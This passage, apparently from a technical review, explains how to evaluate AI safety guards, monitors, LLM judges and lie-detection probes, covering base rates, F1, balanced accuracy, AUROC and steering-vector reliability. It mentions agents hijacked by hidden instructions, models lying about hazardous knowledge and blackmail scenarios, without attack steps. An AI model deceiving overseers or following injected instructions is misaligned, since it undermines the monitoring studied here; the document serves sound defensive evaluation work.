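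Some guards have a setting that makes the problem worse. Qwen3Guard can label an item "controversial", and evaluators can count that label as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) uses the better mode for each benchmark when it averages F1, and Manohararajah and Thangarasa do the same. On a harmful-only set, strict mode can never score lower than loose mode, because there are no safe items to flag by mistake. In *AprielGuard*'s results for the 8B model, strict mode raises recall from 0.76 to 0.94 on the harmful-only set Aya Redteaming, but lowers F1 from 0.81 to 0.63 on ToxicChat, a mixed set of real user prompts.

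*Granite Guardian* (2024) instead pools its harm benchmarks into one large set before calculating any statistics. Every statistic is then defined, but precision depends on how many items from harmful-only benchmarks the pool contains. Adding another 50 harmful transcripts to the 1,000 would raise the example monitor's precision from 61.2% to 75.9%, assuming the same recall.

### Perfect precision from three flags

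Precision can be almost as uninformative on a mixed set if the guard hardly flags anything. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HazardAuditor*, tested guards on records of agent behaviour and found several with perfect precision:

| Guard | Test set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-27B | R-Judge | 100% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | ATBench | 100% | 6.8% | 12.7% |
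| Qwen3-Guard | ATBench | 100% | 10.8% | 19.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | ATBench | 100% | 16.4% | 28.2% |

Some of these perfect scores are weaker evidence than others. R-Judge has about 300 unsafe records, so ShieldGemma-27B's recall of 1.0% means it correctly flagged about three of them. Since roughly 53% of all the records are unsafe, three flags placed at random would all be correct about 15% of the time. Its perfect score is therefore almost no evidence that the guard can recognise unsafe behaviour.

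Qwen3-Guard's result on ATBench, by contrast, shows that it can recognise some unsafe behaviour, although it misses nearly nine in ten unsafe records. The existing guards' recalls on ATBench are all multiples of 0.4%, which fits a set with 250 unsafe records. Qwen3-Guard therefore flagged about 27 records, all of them correctly. About half the records in the set are unsafe, so random flagging would almost never produce that result.

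Its precision didn't carry over to R-Judge, where it was 25.4% with a recall of 5.5%. Flags placed at random would have done better.

Feng and colleagues warn that precision is not enough to judge guards that rarely flag anything. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) likewise advise reading precision together with recall. In their tests on prompts, reasoning and responses from chat models, the ShieldGemma guards had much higher recall than precision. ShieldGemma's lack of flags on R-Judge is therefore probably due to a failure to handle agent records, not a setting that makes it flag little in general.

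Feng and colleagues contrast the silent guards with their own, HazardAuditor, whose precision and recall are never more than 1.1 points apart. That comparison may mix two definitions of precision and recall. On ATBench, they report a precision of 89.5% and a recall of 88.4% for HazardAuditor, which would make F1 88.9%, but their table lists 88.3%. The recall also equals the accuracy. Both would happen if they had averaged each statistic over the safe and unsafe classes. The small gap would then be little indication of how many unsafe records HazardAuditor misses.

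Velarde and colleagues give a teaching example of a classifier that makes no false alarms and finds 5 of 100 positives. Their table lists its precision as 1.00 and its recall as 0.50. The recall should be 0.05, as the F1 of 0.10 in the same column also implies.

### Why a refusal test needs harmless requests

Many tests of chat models send only harmful requests and count refusals. The attack success rate is then one minus the refusal rate, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect 0%. The test includes no harmless requests, such as help with a tax return, so it can't detect that the model refuses those too.

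*AutoBencher* (2024) uses this definition in an automated search for topics on which models answer harmful prompts. The search maximises the attack success rate and requires every prompt to be harmful. This is reasonable for finding weaknesses, since each answered prompt is a failure whatever the model does on other prompts. But the attack success rate on harmful prompts isn't enough to rank models by how well they separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

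Results from Zhao and colleagues show how misleading such a ranking can be. Part of their benchmark consists only of unsafe queries with added text meant to fool the guard. Llama-Guard-3-1B caught 44% of these, the highest score among the 11 existing guards, followed by gpt-oss-safeguard-20B at 43%. But on the basic queries, which include both classes, Llama-Guard-3-1B did no better than flagging at random: it flagged 46% of the unsafe queries and 46% of the safe ones. gpt-oss-safeguard-20B flagged 94% of the unsafe queries and 27% of the safe ones.

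Scores near 100% can hide just as much. Manohararajah and Thangarasa also ran their six guards on the thousand hardest prompts from OR-Bench, which sound toxic but are harmless. The recall column is calculated from their F1 scores:

| Guard | F1, HarmBench prompts | Implied recall | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 100.0 | 100% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 100.0 | 100% | 82.2% |
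| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 98.3 | 96.7% | 72.7% |
| Polyglot-DC2-Guard | 98.3 | 96.7% | 7.2% |
| Polyglot-DC1-Guard | 98.1 | 96.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 97.6 | 95.3% | 10.6% |

The two guards with perfect HarmBench scores raised the most false alarms. Polyglot-DC2-Guard and Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B have the same HarmBench score, yet one flagged ten times as many harmless prompts as the other. These prompts are meant to be difficult, so the false-alarm rates are higher than ordinary users would see. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b flagged 17.8% of the prompts in PHTest, another set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Its results also depend on the written policy that Manohararajah and Thangarasa gave it.

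Adding harmless requests works because a model that ignores its input refuses harmful and harmless requests about equally often. To refuse one group more often than the other, a model has to respond to some difference between them.

The harmless requests also have to resemble the harmful ones, or a filter could tell them apart by a trivial difference. Suppose the harmful requests are about how to break into a house and the harmless ones are maths problems. A filter that looks for the words "break into" would score perfectly on both sets. It would fail if the harmless requests were about the legal penalties people face when they break into a house, because those requests contain the same words and differ in intent.

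XSTest, which tests for exaggerated caution, pairs safe prompts with contrasting unsafe ones for this reason. Zhao and colleagues built their basic queries similarly, making the smallest edits that would turn an unsafe query into a safe one. They also rewrote 1,000 unsafe responses into safe ones of similar length, tone and level of detail, so that a guard couldn't rely on style.

Closely matched examples are harder to label correctly. When Zhao and colleagues asked people to judge samples from the benchmark, individual judgements agreed with the official labels 88.1% of the time on the basic queries but only 72.6% on the responses, which were deliberately borderline. Some apparent false alarms on a matched set will therefore be cases where people disagree about the label.

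A guard that flags nothing can also score well on a test set of only benign items. OpenAI's omni-moderation tool had a false positive rate of 0.00 on the safe items in the benchmark but caught at most 2% of the unsafe ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore highlighted the best false positive rates only among guards with a recall of at least 0.5.

### When harmful items are enough

Recall is calculated only from harmful items, so a harmful-only set measures it properly. Benign transcripts add nothing to an estimate of how many attacks a monitor misses, so a team that wants only that estimate should spend its whole labelling budget on attacks. *AprielGuard*'s recall of 0.97 on SimpleSafetyTests, a harmful-only set, is therefore valid. Reporting the same result as "F1 98.5%" or "100% precision" would wrongly suggest that the test also measured false alarms.

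Recall can still be inflated if the model has already seen some of the test data. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a recall of 0.999 on a set of Russian prompt-injection attacks, with four misses, but warns against reading this as an independent estimate because the model had seen part of the set before. On S-Eval, another attack set, removing a contaminated category lowered the guard's recall from 0.806 to 0.784. Some of that drop may have come from removing easy attacks, since the guard had caught 99.6% of that category.

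A paper that reports F1 for a harmful-only set can usually be corrected without new experiments. Converting the score to recall and recomputing the F1 average without the set each take one line of arithmetic. Calculating the false positive rate requires benign items, but many of these papers already have them in their mixed sets.

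## Accuracy, F1 and AUROC when one label is rare or common

When a test set contains both harmful and benign items, all the usual statistics are defined, but many still depend on the proportion of each. A score can look high yet be close to the constant baseline, which is the score a monitor would get by giving the same answer every time. You can calculate this baseline from the base rate alone.

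### Accuracy and the majority class

A constant baseline that always predicts the more common label has an accuracy equal to that label's share of the data. On the 1,000 transcripts, the baseline's accuracy was 95.0% and the real monitor's was 96.1%.

The gap came from the 30 harmful transcripts the monitor caught minus its 19 false alarms, and the same subtraction works for any test set:

- accuracy of the monitor − accuracy of "always benign" = (TP − FP) / all transcripts

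So the monitor has higher accuracy than "always benign" only if more than half of its flags are correct, which is a strange requirement for a safety monitor. If 1% of the transcripts were harmful instead of 5%, the same monitor would have an accuracy of 97.6%, against 99.0% for "always benign". But about 23% of its flags would still be correct, which would make it useful to someone looking for rare harmful transcripts.

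Accuracy can also mislead in medical detection when cases are rare. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes RARE25, a competition to find early signs of cancer in images of the oesophagus. One team reported 97.25% accuracy on its own validation images, with a precision of 77.8% and a recall of 65.6%. Those figures are consistent with 619 images, with 21 cases caught, 11 missed and 6 false alarms. With those counts, calling every image normal would have scored 94.8% accuracy.

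The average accuracy across a whole field can be lower than the accuracy of always giving the more common label. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 3,653 models that classify people's statements as lies or truths. Average accuracy was 74.4% when half the statements were lies, and the predicted average is 77% when the more common label makes up 60% of the data. When that label makes up 90%, the predicted average is 83.6%, below the 90% from always giving that label. If the trend between those two predictions is smooth, always giving the more common label becomes more accurate than the average model once that label makes up about 82% of the data.

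The models still seem able to detect lies, since 74.4% is well above the 50% baseline for balanced data. Loconte and colleagues conclude that the models make too little use of the imbalance. A model could raise its accuracy by choosing the common label more often, but one that always chose it would score 90% and detect nothing. Readers could be misled because 83.6% looks like an improvement on 74.4%.

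### The constant baseline for F1

F1 leaves out true negatives, so "always benign" gets no credit from it. The constant answer to worry about is "always harmful". Suppose a test has *N* items and a base rate of π. Flagging everything gives π*N* true positives, (1 − π)*N* false positives and no false negatives, so:

- F1 = 2π*N* / (2π*N* + (1 − π)*N*) = 2π / (1 + π)

Among monitors that ignore the input, one that flags everything has the highest F1 on average. A monitor that flags a random share *q* of the items has a precision of about π and a recall of about *q*, so its F1 is about 2π*q* / (π + *q*), which rises with *q*.

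| Base rate | Accuracy of the more common answer | F1 of "always harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 66.7% |
| 80% | 80% | 88.9% |
| 90% | 90% | 94.7% |

When harmful items are rare, F1 is much harder to game than accuracy. The example monitor's F1 of 60.6% is far above its baseline of 9.5%. But this advantage depends on which label counts as positive. If benign were the positive label, the same monitor's F1 would be 97.9%, while labeling every transcript benign would score 97.4%.

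Agent-safety test sets often contain many harmful items, which raises the F1 baseline. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven evaluations of programs that detect compromised or abnormal agents. In the test sets with both classes, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. The F1 baseline therefore ranges from about 28% to 93%, so an F1 of 90% could be excellent in one of these papers and below the baseline in another.

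The clearest case is R-Judge, the published test mentioned in the first section, on which answering "unsafe" every time beat five of 21 models. Wang and colleagues used a version with 571 records of agent behaviour, 301 of them (52.7%) unsafe and 270 benign. Answering "unsafe" every time therefore gets an F1 of 0.690. The five models that did worse scored between 0.30 and 0.57. The model o3-mini had the highest specificity, correctly clearing 97% of the benign records, but its F1 was only 0.702.

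Wang and colleagues published specificity and balanced accuracy for 18 of the models. Recall and F1 follow from those, apart from small rounding errors:

| Model | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | Implied recall | Implied F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
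| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

Llama-3.1-8B and o3-mini have almost the same F1, although Llama-3.1-8B called 96% of the benign records unsafe and o3-mini called only 3% of them unsafe. A developer who picked a monitor by F1 would see little difference between them. F1 is still informative here, since DeepSeek-V3 is the best of these models on both F1 and balanced accuracy, but it can mislead when models differ in how readily they answer "unsafe".

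Wang and colleagues say that all five models below the baseline discriminate between safe and unsafe records. Claude-3-Haiku may do no better than chance, since its balanced accuracy of 0.51 has a standard error of about 0.02. GPT-4.1-nano's balanced accuracy of 0.59 is clearly better than chance, but its F1 is still 20 points below that of the constant answer.

A second benchmark, *PreAct-Bench* (2026), may contain an actual example of a model giving the constant answer. It tests whether models can predict from the early steps of a plan that it will end in something unethical, as half of its 1,000 plans do. One of the smallest models tested, Qwen3-0.6B-Instruct, had an F1 of 0.667 in each of the five subject areas. Answering "unethical" every time gives exactly that score when half the plans are unethical, so the model almost certainly did this. It scored higher than the larger Qwen3-4B-Instruct,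 at 0.510, and three guard models, at 0.175 to 0.261.

This affects the benchmark's conclusion that letting a model reason before it answers makes its predictions worse. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-0.6B's F1 fell by 0.082. But if the model was giving a constant answer without reasoning, it had no predictive ability to lose, and its F1 could even have fallen because it had started to tell the plans apart. Larger models may be different, and F1 fell by 0.208 for one of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Recall and specificity would show whether reasoning made either model's predictions worse.

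### Balanced accuracy and its rivals

Balanced accuracy is 0.5 for any monitor that always gives the same answer, and three other statistics also don't reward such a monitor. Youden's *J* is balanced accuracy on a different scale. Matthews correlation (MCC) is the correlation between the monitor's answers and the true labels. Cohen's kappa compares the monitor's accuracy with the accuracy expected if it flagged the same number of items at random.

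- *J* = recall + specificity − 1 = recall − false positive rate
- MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))
- kappa = (accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy)

A constant answer gets 0 for *J* and kappa. MCC comes out as 0/0, which software usually reports as 0.

The table below gives the example monitor's scores at four base rates. The monitor's recall is 60% and its false positive rate is 2% at all four, so only the mix of transcripts changes.

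| Statistic | 50% harmful | 5% harmful | 1% harmful | 0.01% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.0% | 96.1% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| Precision | 96.8% | 61.2% | 23.3% | 0.3% |
| F1 | 74.1% | 60.6% | 33.5% | 0.6% |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.0% | 79.0% | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| Youden's *J* | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.01 |

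Balanced accuracy and *J* stay the same because they use only rates within each class, so they are suitable for comparing monitors tested on different mixes of classes. MCC and kappa fall along with precision, so they are closer to what a user would experience, but only if the test has the same mix as real use.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, make the case for balanced accuracy in one particular job, which is choosing an LLM judge. An LLM judge is a language model that labels other models' outputs, and evaluators use it to compare how often those models misbehave. If a model's true rate of violations is *x*, the judge will measure:

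- measured rate = recall × *x* + false positive rate × (1 − *x*)

When a judge is used to compare two models, its false positive rate adds the same amount to both measured rates, and the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by *J*. With the example monitor as judge, true rates of 2% and 6% would be measured as about 3.2% and 5.5%, so a gap of 4 percentage points shrinks to 2.3.

One of their examples has 1,000 responses, of which 83 are violations. Judge A catches 63 of them and raises 133 false alarms. Judge B catches 47 and raises 69. Judge B has higher accuracy (89.5% to 84.7%) and slightly higher F1, while Judge A has higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%). A judge that always answered "no violation" would be more accurate than either, at 91.7%, so accuracy is the wrong metric for choosing between them.

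Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulations in which they used each statistic to choose which of three judges would best rank five models by violation rate. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulations drew each judge's recall and false positive rate at random between 0 and 1, so about half the judges were worse than guessing. Real judges are rarely that bad, so the margins could differ for them.

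The argument from *J* also leaves out noise. In another of their examples, 20% of the responses are violations. Judge A catches 25% of the violations and wrongly flags 2.5% of the other responses, while Judge B catches 20% and wrongly flags none. Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy, 61% to 60%, but its false alarms make its measured rates noisier. Detecting the same difference between two models with violation rates near 20% would take about 25% fewer responses with Judge B. Balanced accuracy is therefore a good default for choosing a judge, but it can lead to the wrong choice when the candidates score close together and one has far fewer false alarms.

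Weighting recall and specificity equally also implies that a miss matters more than a false alarm when harmful transcripts are rare. In the example test set, one missed harmful transcript lowers recall by 1/50 and one false alarm lowers specificity by 1/950, so balanced accuracy weights a miss 19 times as heavily as a false alarm. At one harmful transcript in 10,000, the ratio is 9,999. That might be right for a monitor that looks for attempts to build a weapon, but far too high for one that looks for rude replies.

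*An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (Nikolopoulos, 2025) examines how these statistics behave when events such as loan defaults become very rare. A forecaster who gives each case a score has to choose a threshold for raising an alarm, usually the one that maximises some statistic. In simulations with events as rare as one in a million, the best threshold for F1 rose from about 0.55 to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, a level at which the forecaster hardly ever raises an alarm. The best threshold for MCC rose almost the same way.

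In theory, balanced accuracy shouldn't have this problem, because its best threshold depends only on how the two classes score. In the simulations, though, that threshold moved too, from 0.22 to 0.78 in one setting. Nikolopoulos counts this against balanced accuracy, but the threshold may have moved because the scores of the two simulated classes grew further apart as events became rarer. The area under the ROC curve, explained below, doesn't depend on the base rate either, yet it rose from 0.88 to nearly 1 in one setting, which suggests that the classes did become easier to separate.

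Whether a rising threshold is a fault is also debatable. If each miss and each false alarm does a fixed amount of harm, raising fewer alarms as events become rarer is the correct response. Nikolopoulos replies that in fields such as banking supervision, a miss does more harm as events become rarer. The paper's alternative is recall / (α × false positive rate + 1 − α), where α sets how much false alarms matter. This metric also has a constant baseline, because flagging everything scores 1 whatever α is. With α at 0.1, a value used in the simulations, the example monitor would score 0.67, below that baseline.

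Evaluations still need to report recall and specificity alongside any of these statistics. When one judge has better recall and another has better specificity, the choice between them depends on how harmful misses are relative to false alarms, and an average hides this. Collot and colleagues prefer a single number because such cases arise, but they also advise checking the confusion matrix.

The choice of statistic can reverse a finding. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models' R-Judge results with how often the models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. After adjusting for general knowledge, the correlation was +0.41 when R-Judge was scored by specificity, +0.19 by balanced accuracy and −0.46 by recall. None of these correlations is firm with so few models, but a paper that reported only specificity would have given a very different impression from one that reported only recall.

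### Precision at the base rate in use

Someone who runs a monitor mostly wants to know what share of its alarms will be real. If *R* is recall and *F* is the false positive rate, then:

- precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*)

Suppose one transcript in 10,000 is harmful. Out of a million transcripts, 100 are harmful and the example monitor catches 60. It also flags 2% of the 999,900 benign ones, which is 19,998 false alarms. Its precision is 60 / 20,058, or about 0.3%, compared with 61.2% on the test set.

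The monitor could still be worth running. Reading 20,058 transcripts to find 60 harmful ones is much better than reading a million to find 100, and a second, more expensive model could do most of the reading. But too few of the monitor's alarms are real for anyone to act on them automatically. For half of them to be real, with the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.006%. The test set is too small to confirm such a rate. If a monitor raised no false alarms on 950 benign transcripts, its actual false positive rate could still be 0.3%. Showing that the rate was below 0.006% would take about 50,000 benign transcripts with no false alarms.

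*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports one detector's precision on three pools of data. Precision was 100% on the first pool, which was guaranteed because every item was positive, and 91% on the second, where 82% of items were positive. The average of the two, 95.5%, would have been a badly wrong estimate for the third pool, where 10.5% of items were positive. Measured precision there was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% predicted by the formula above.

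The base rate can also change which detector looks better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble of several, and its main results ranked the ensemble higher. If 1% of images were AI-generated, the single detector would rank higher on precision, with 56.5% of its alarms correct compared with 12.8% of the ensemble's. The ensemble's false positive rate was 9.4 times as high, while its recall, calculated from these figures, was only about 6% higher in relative terms.

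Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations, none of which varied the share of attacks. They did vary it when testing their own detectors of hijacked agents, meaning agents that hidden instructions have turned against the user. At an attack rate of 2%, one detector, which used an agent's tool calls and behavior, had a precision of 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every real one.

They also tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that uses a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. Running on an open model, it had a precision of 9.6% at an attack rate of 2%. The test data came from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, and 85% of the records were successful attacks. By the formula, the monitor would have a precision of about 97% at that 85% attack rate, with the same error rates.

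The formula assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same in use, but they may not. Abbasi and colleagues held the attack rate at 2% and changed the share of hard negatives (harmless records that resemble attacks), and the first detector's precision varied between 3.9% and 11.7%. A company whose agents often do unusual but legitimate things will get more false alarms than the test suggests. The true attack rate is also usually unknown, so it makes sense to calculate precision for several rates, as Abbasi and colleagues did for rates from 1% to 10%.

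### AUROC and recall at a low false positive rate

Many monitors give each transcript a score and flag those that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful transcripts but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

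For a monitor that only answers yes or no, the ROC curve has a single point between its two ends, and the area under it equals the balanced accuracy. The example monitor's AUROC would be 0.79. Like balanced accuracy, AUROC doesn't change with the base rate, so you can't tell from it how many alarms will be false.

AUROC also counts every part of the curve equally, including thresholds nobody would use. If a team can tolerate a false positive rate of 1% at most, only the first hundredth of the curve matters to it. Two invented monitors show how badly this can mislead:

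- Monitor A gives half of the harmful transcripts a higher score than any benign one, and scores the other half at random. Its AUROC is 0.75.
- Monitor B gives 1% of the benign transcripts its highest scores, then ranks every harmful transcript above all the remaining benign ones. Its AUROC is 0.99.

When one transcript in 10,000 is harmful, Monitor A is the better one to use, even though its AUROC is much lower. It can catch half of the harmful transcripts with no false alarms. Monitor B can't catch any until it has flagged 1% of the benign ones, so its precision never gets above about 1%.

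Real results show a milder version of this. The hijacking detector had an AUROC of 0.879 but a precision of 7.6%, and AlignmentCheck had an AUROC of 0.930 but a precision of 9.6%. In the RARE25 competition, the winning team's AUROC was 0.920. With the threshold set to catch 90% of cancers, its precision was 32% on the full test set, where 12% of the images showed cancer. Precision was only 3.5% at the ratio the organisers expected in practice, one cancer image for every 100 normal ones, and no other team did better. Balanced accuracy wouldn't have revealed the problem either, since these figures imply it was roughly 82%. Jaspers and colleagues warn that both balanced accuracy and AUROC can overstate clinical usefulness.

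A better summary for a monitor of rare events is recall at a fixed, low false positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%. The evaluator sets the threshold so that the monitor flags that share of benign items, and reports the share of harmful items it catches. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) reports this recall alongside AUROC. It tests whether probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, can learn to spot rare misbehaviour from a few examples.

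A change to a method can raise AUROC while lowering recall at a fixed false positive rate. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to recognise spam emails using one to ten examples of spam and either an equal number of ordinary emails or a much larger number. On emails like those in training, using more ordinary emails raised both AUROC (by 0.045) and recall at a 1% false positive rate (by 0.093). When they tested the same probes on text messages, using more ordinary emails raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031. The differences are small, but someone planning to use the probe on new kinds of messages would want to know that recall fell.

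The test set was half positive and half negative, although the paper is about rare misbehaviour. This doesn't distort either statistic, because both compare rates within each class. But a false positive rate of 1% is too high for very rare events. If one transcript in 10,000 is harmful, even a probe with perfect recall would have a precision of about 1% at that false positive rate. The right limit depends on the base rate and on how many false alarms the reviewers can handle.

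Some probe researchers still have a good reason to prefer AUROC. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) use it as their main statistic in *Beyond Liars' Bench* because they are asking whether a language model's internal activity differs between lies and honest answers, not trying to build a working lie detector. They accept that a detector in use would need a strict limit on false positives, and leave that to later work.

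Their results support this choice. In one test, models answered multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, and some of the answers were lies. Three kinds of probe had almost the same AUROC, between 0.62 and 0.64, but at the default threshold their recalls were 0.96, 0.39 and 0. The probes ranked the answers about equally well, so the recalls differed mainly because of where the default threshold fell in each probe's range of scores. A paper that reported only recall would have made the third probe look unable to detect lies.

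In another test, models falsely denied knowing about hazardous topics. Most probes had an AUROC between 0.12 and 0.19, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and recall close to zero. The probes consistently gave these lies lower scores than the honest answers, so whatever they had learned from other lies led them to rank these the wrong way round. Moustafa and colleagues could see this only because AUROC uses the whole ranking. Recall alone would suggest that the probes had no information about these lies.

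A low AUROC is also informative when evaluating monitors. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one benchmark and tested them on AgentDojo, where their AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52. One of these detectors reached 0.996 when trained and tested within AgentDojo. When a detector ranks examples no better than chance, changing the threshold is unlikely to help, and there is little point in calculating precision at different base rates. That calculation is worth doing when the AUROC is high on relevant data.

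## Averages of logit gaps

Rates such as recall and accuracy change only when a model gives a different answer. Researchers who alter a model's internal workings often want to detect smaller effects, so they average the logit gap between two answer tokens over many prompts. If a change moves the gap between "yes" and "no" from −3 to −1, the model still answers "no" but is closer to answering "yes".

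Logit gaps also suit experiments on activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next. In its last step, a language model multiplies its final activations by a fixed table of weights to get the logits, so a logit gap is a weighted sum of those activations. Converting logits to probabilities adds a nonlinear step. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) preferred logit gaps to probabilities for this reason in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. Both measures rank outputs in the same order, but the gap is likely to change more nearly in proportion to changes in the activations.

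### What one logit is worth

If a model is choosing between only two answers, a gap of *g* gives the first answer this probability:

- probability = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵍ)

The same change in the gap can therefore mean very different changes in behaviour. Each row below shows an increase of exactly one logit:

| Gap before | Gap after | Probability before | Probability after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
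| −6 | −5 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.4 points |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | 37.8% | 62.2% | 24.5 points |
| +5 | +6 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.4 points |

Only the middle row changes the model's preferred answer. A reported mean increase of one logit could come from a model that changed most of its answers or from one that changed none.

Small changes in probability can still matter. In the first row, the chance of the answer nearly triples. If that answer is a harmful action and an agent has a million opportunities to take it, the change adds about 4,200 harmful actions. So the starting gaps are worth reporting along with the change.

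The formula also leaves out every other token. A model that is about to refuse can have a gap of +4 between "yes" and "no" while giving both almost no probability. This is the valid-output problem again, and the remedy is to report the two answers' total probability.

### Steering that works on average

Mean gaps are the usual measure of success in steering, which pushes a model toward or away from a trait, such as flattery or a willingness to accept correction, by changing its activations as it runs. Tan and colleagues tested a popular method called contrastive activation addition. It starts with multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the trait. For a preference for quick rewards, the question might offer $10 now or $100 in a week. The researcher records the model's activations with each answer filled in, subtracts one set from the other, and averages the differences over many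 questions:

- steering vector = mean of (activations with the trait answer − activations with the other answer)
- steered activations = ordinary activations + λ × steering vector

The number λ sets the strength of the push. Tan and colleagues used seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and calculated the mean logit gap between the trait answer and the other answer at each one. They then fitted a straight line to the seven means and called its slope the steerability of the dataset. With those seven strengths, the slope works out as:

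- steerability = (sum of λ × mean gap at λ) / 7

The 7 is the sum of the squared strengths. The formula only multiplies the means by constants and adds them, so a dataset's steerability is exactly the average of its individual prompts' slopes. It can therefore obscure differences between prompts, as any mean can.

A few extreme prompts can give the mean change the opposite sign from the change on most prompts. The table compares two invented steering vectors that both have a mean change of +0.55. Vector A changes the logit gap by −0.5 on nine prompts and by +10 on one, while vector B changes it by +0.55 on all ten. Before steering, the gap is +0.2 on five prompts and −0.2 on the other five, including the one that A changes by +10.

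| | Vector A | Vector B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean change in gap | +0.55 | +0.55 |
| Median change in gap | −0.5 | +0.55 |
| Prompts moved as intended | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Trait answers, before and after | 5, then 1 | 5, then 10 |
| Mean probability of the trait answer, before and after | 50.0%, then 44.5% | 50.0%, then 63.3% |

Vector A makes the trait rarer, but its mean logit gap is the same as that of a vector that works every time. Averaging probabilities gets the direction right here because no single prompt can gain more than 100 percentage points. But that average barely reflects changes on prompts where the model is already nearly certain.

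### How many prompts move the wrong way

Real steering vectors are less extreme than vector A, but they still move many prompts the wrong way. Tan and colleagues calculated the slope for individual prompts in 40 datasets and found negative slopes in every dataset. In several datasets, steering moved almost half the prompts away from the trait.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether better training prompts would help. They built steering vectors for Llama-2-7B-chat from seven types of prompt, using 36 datasets of the same kind. The prompt types differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the trait, and five worked examples. They built each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others.

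Averaged over all the datasets, every prompt type raised the mean gap. Yet between 29% and 43% of the test samples moved the wrong way. In individual datasets the share ranged from 3% to 50%. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same experiments, gives more detail about the best datasets:

| Datasets | Mean change in gap | Samples moved the wrong way |
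|---|---|---|
| Six most steerable | +2.12 to +3.15 | 9.5% to 22.5% |
| All 36 | Positive for every prompt type | 29% to 43% |
| Six least steerable | Negative for some prompt types | About half |

So even where steering works best, roughly one sample in ten to one in five goes the wrong way.

These shares should be compared with 50%, because a vector with no consistent effect would probably move about half the samples each way. By that standard, a wrong-way share of 43% is a weak result and 9.5% is a strong one. The share also counts a move of −0.01 the same as a move of −3. Some of the wrong-way samples may have barely moved, and many may have kept the same answer.

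If the changes followed a bell curve and 29% of them went the wrong way, their standard deviation would be about 1.8 times their mean. If 43% did, it would be about 5.7 times their mean. A confidence interval for the mean wouldn't reveal this spread, because with enough samples it can exclude zero even when many of them move the wrong way.

Part of the variation comes from the layout of the questions. Tan and colleagues randomised whether the trait answer was option A or option B, so neither letter had an advantage in the training data. The vectors still often worked better for one letter, and which letter differed between datasets. A balanced test set keeps this from tilting the mean toward one letter, but the mean then combines two different effects. If a vector adds 2 to the gap when the trait answer is A and subtracts 1 when it is B, the mean is +0.5, which describes neither case. Separate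 means for each letter would show the difference.

Another part of the explanation seems to be that the steering vector is itself an average. It summarizes the activation differences from individual questions well if they point in similar directions, but otherwise they partly cancel out and leave a short vector that fits few of the questions. Braun compared the length of the individual differences with the length of their average. The ratio is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if all the differences point the same way. It was typically around 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. Braun and colleagues also found fewer wrong-way samples where the directions agreed more closely, so a researcher can get some warning of unreliable steering before testing it.

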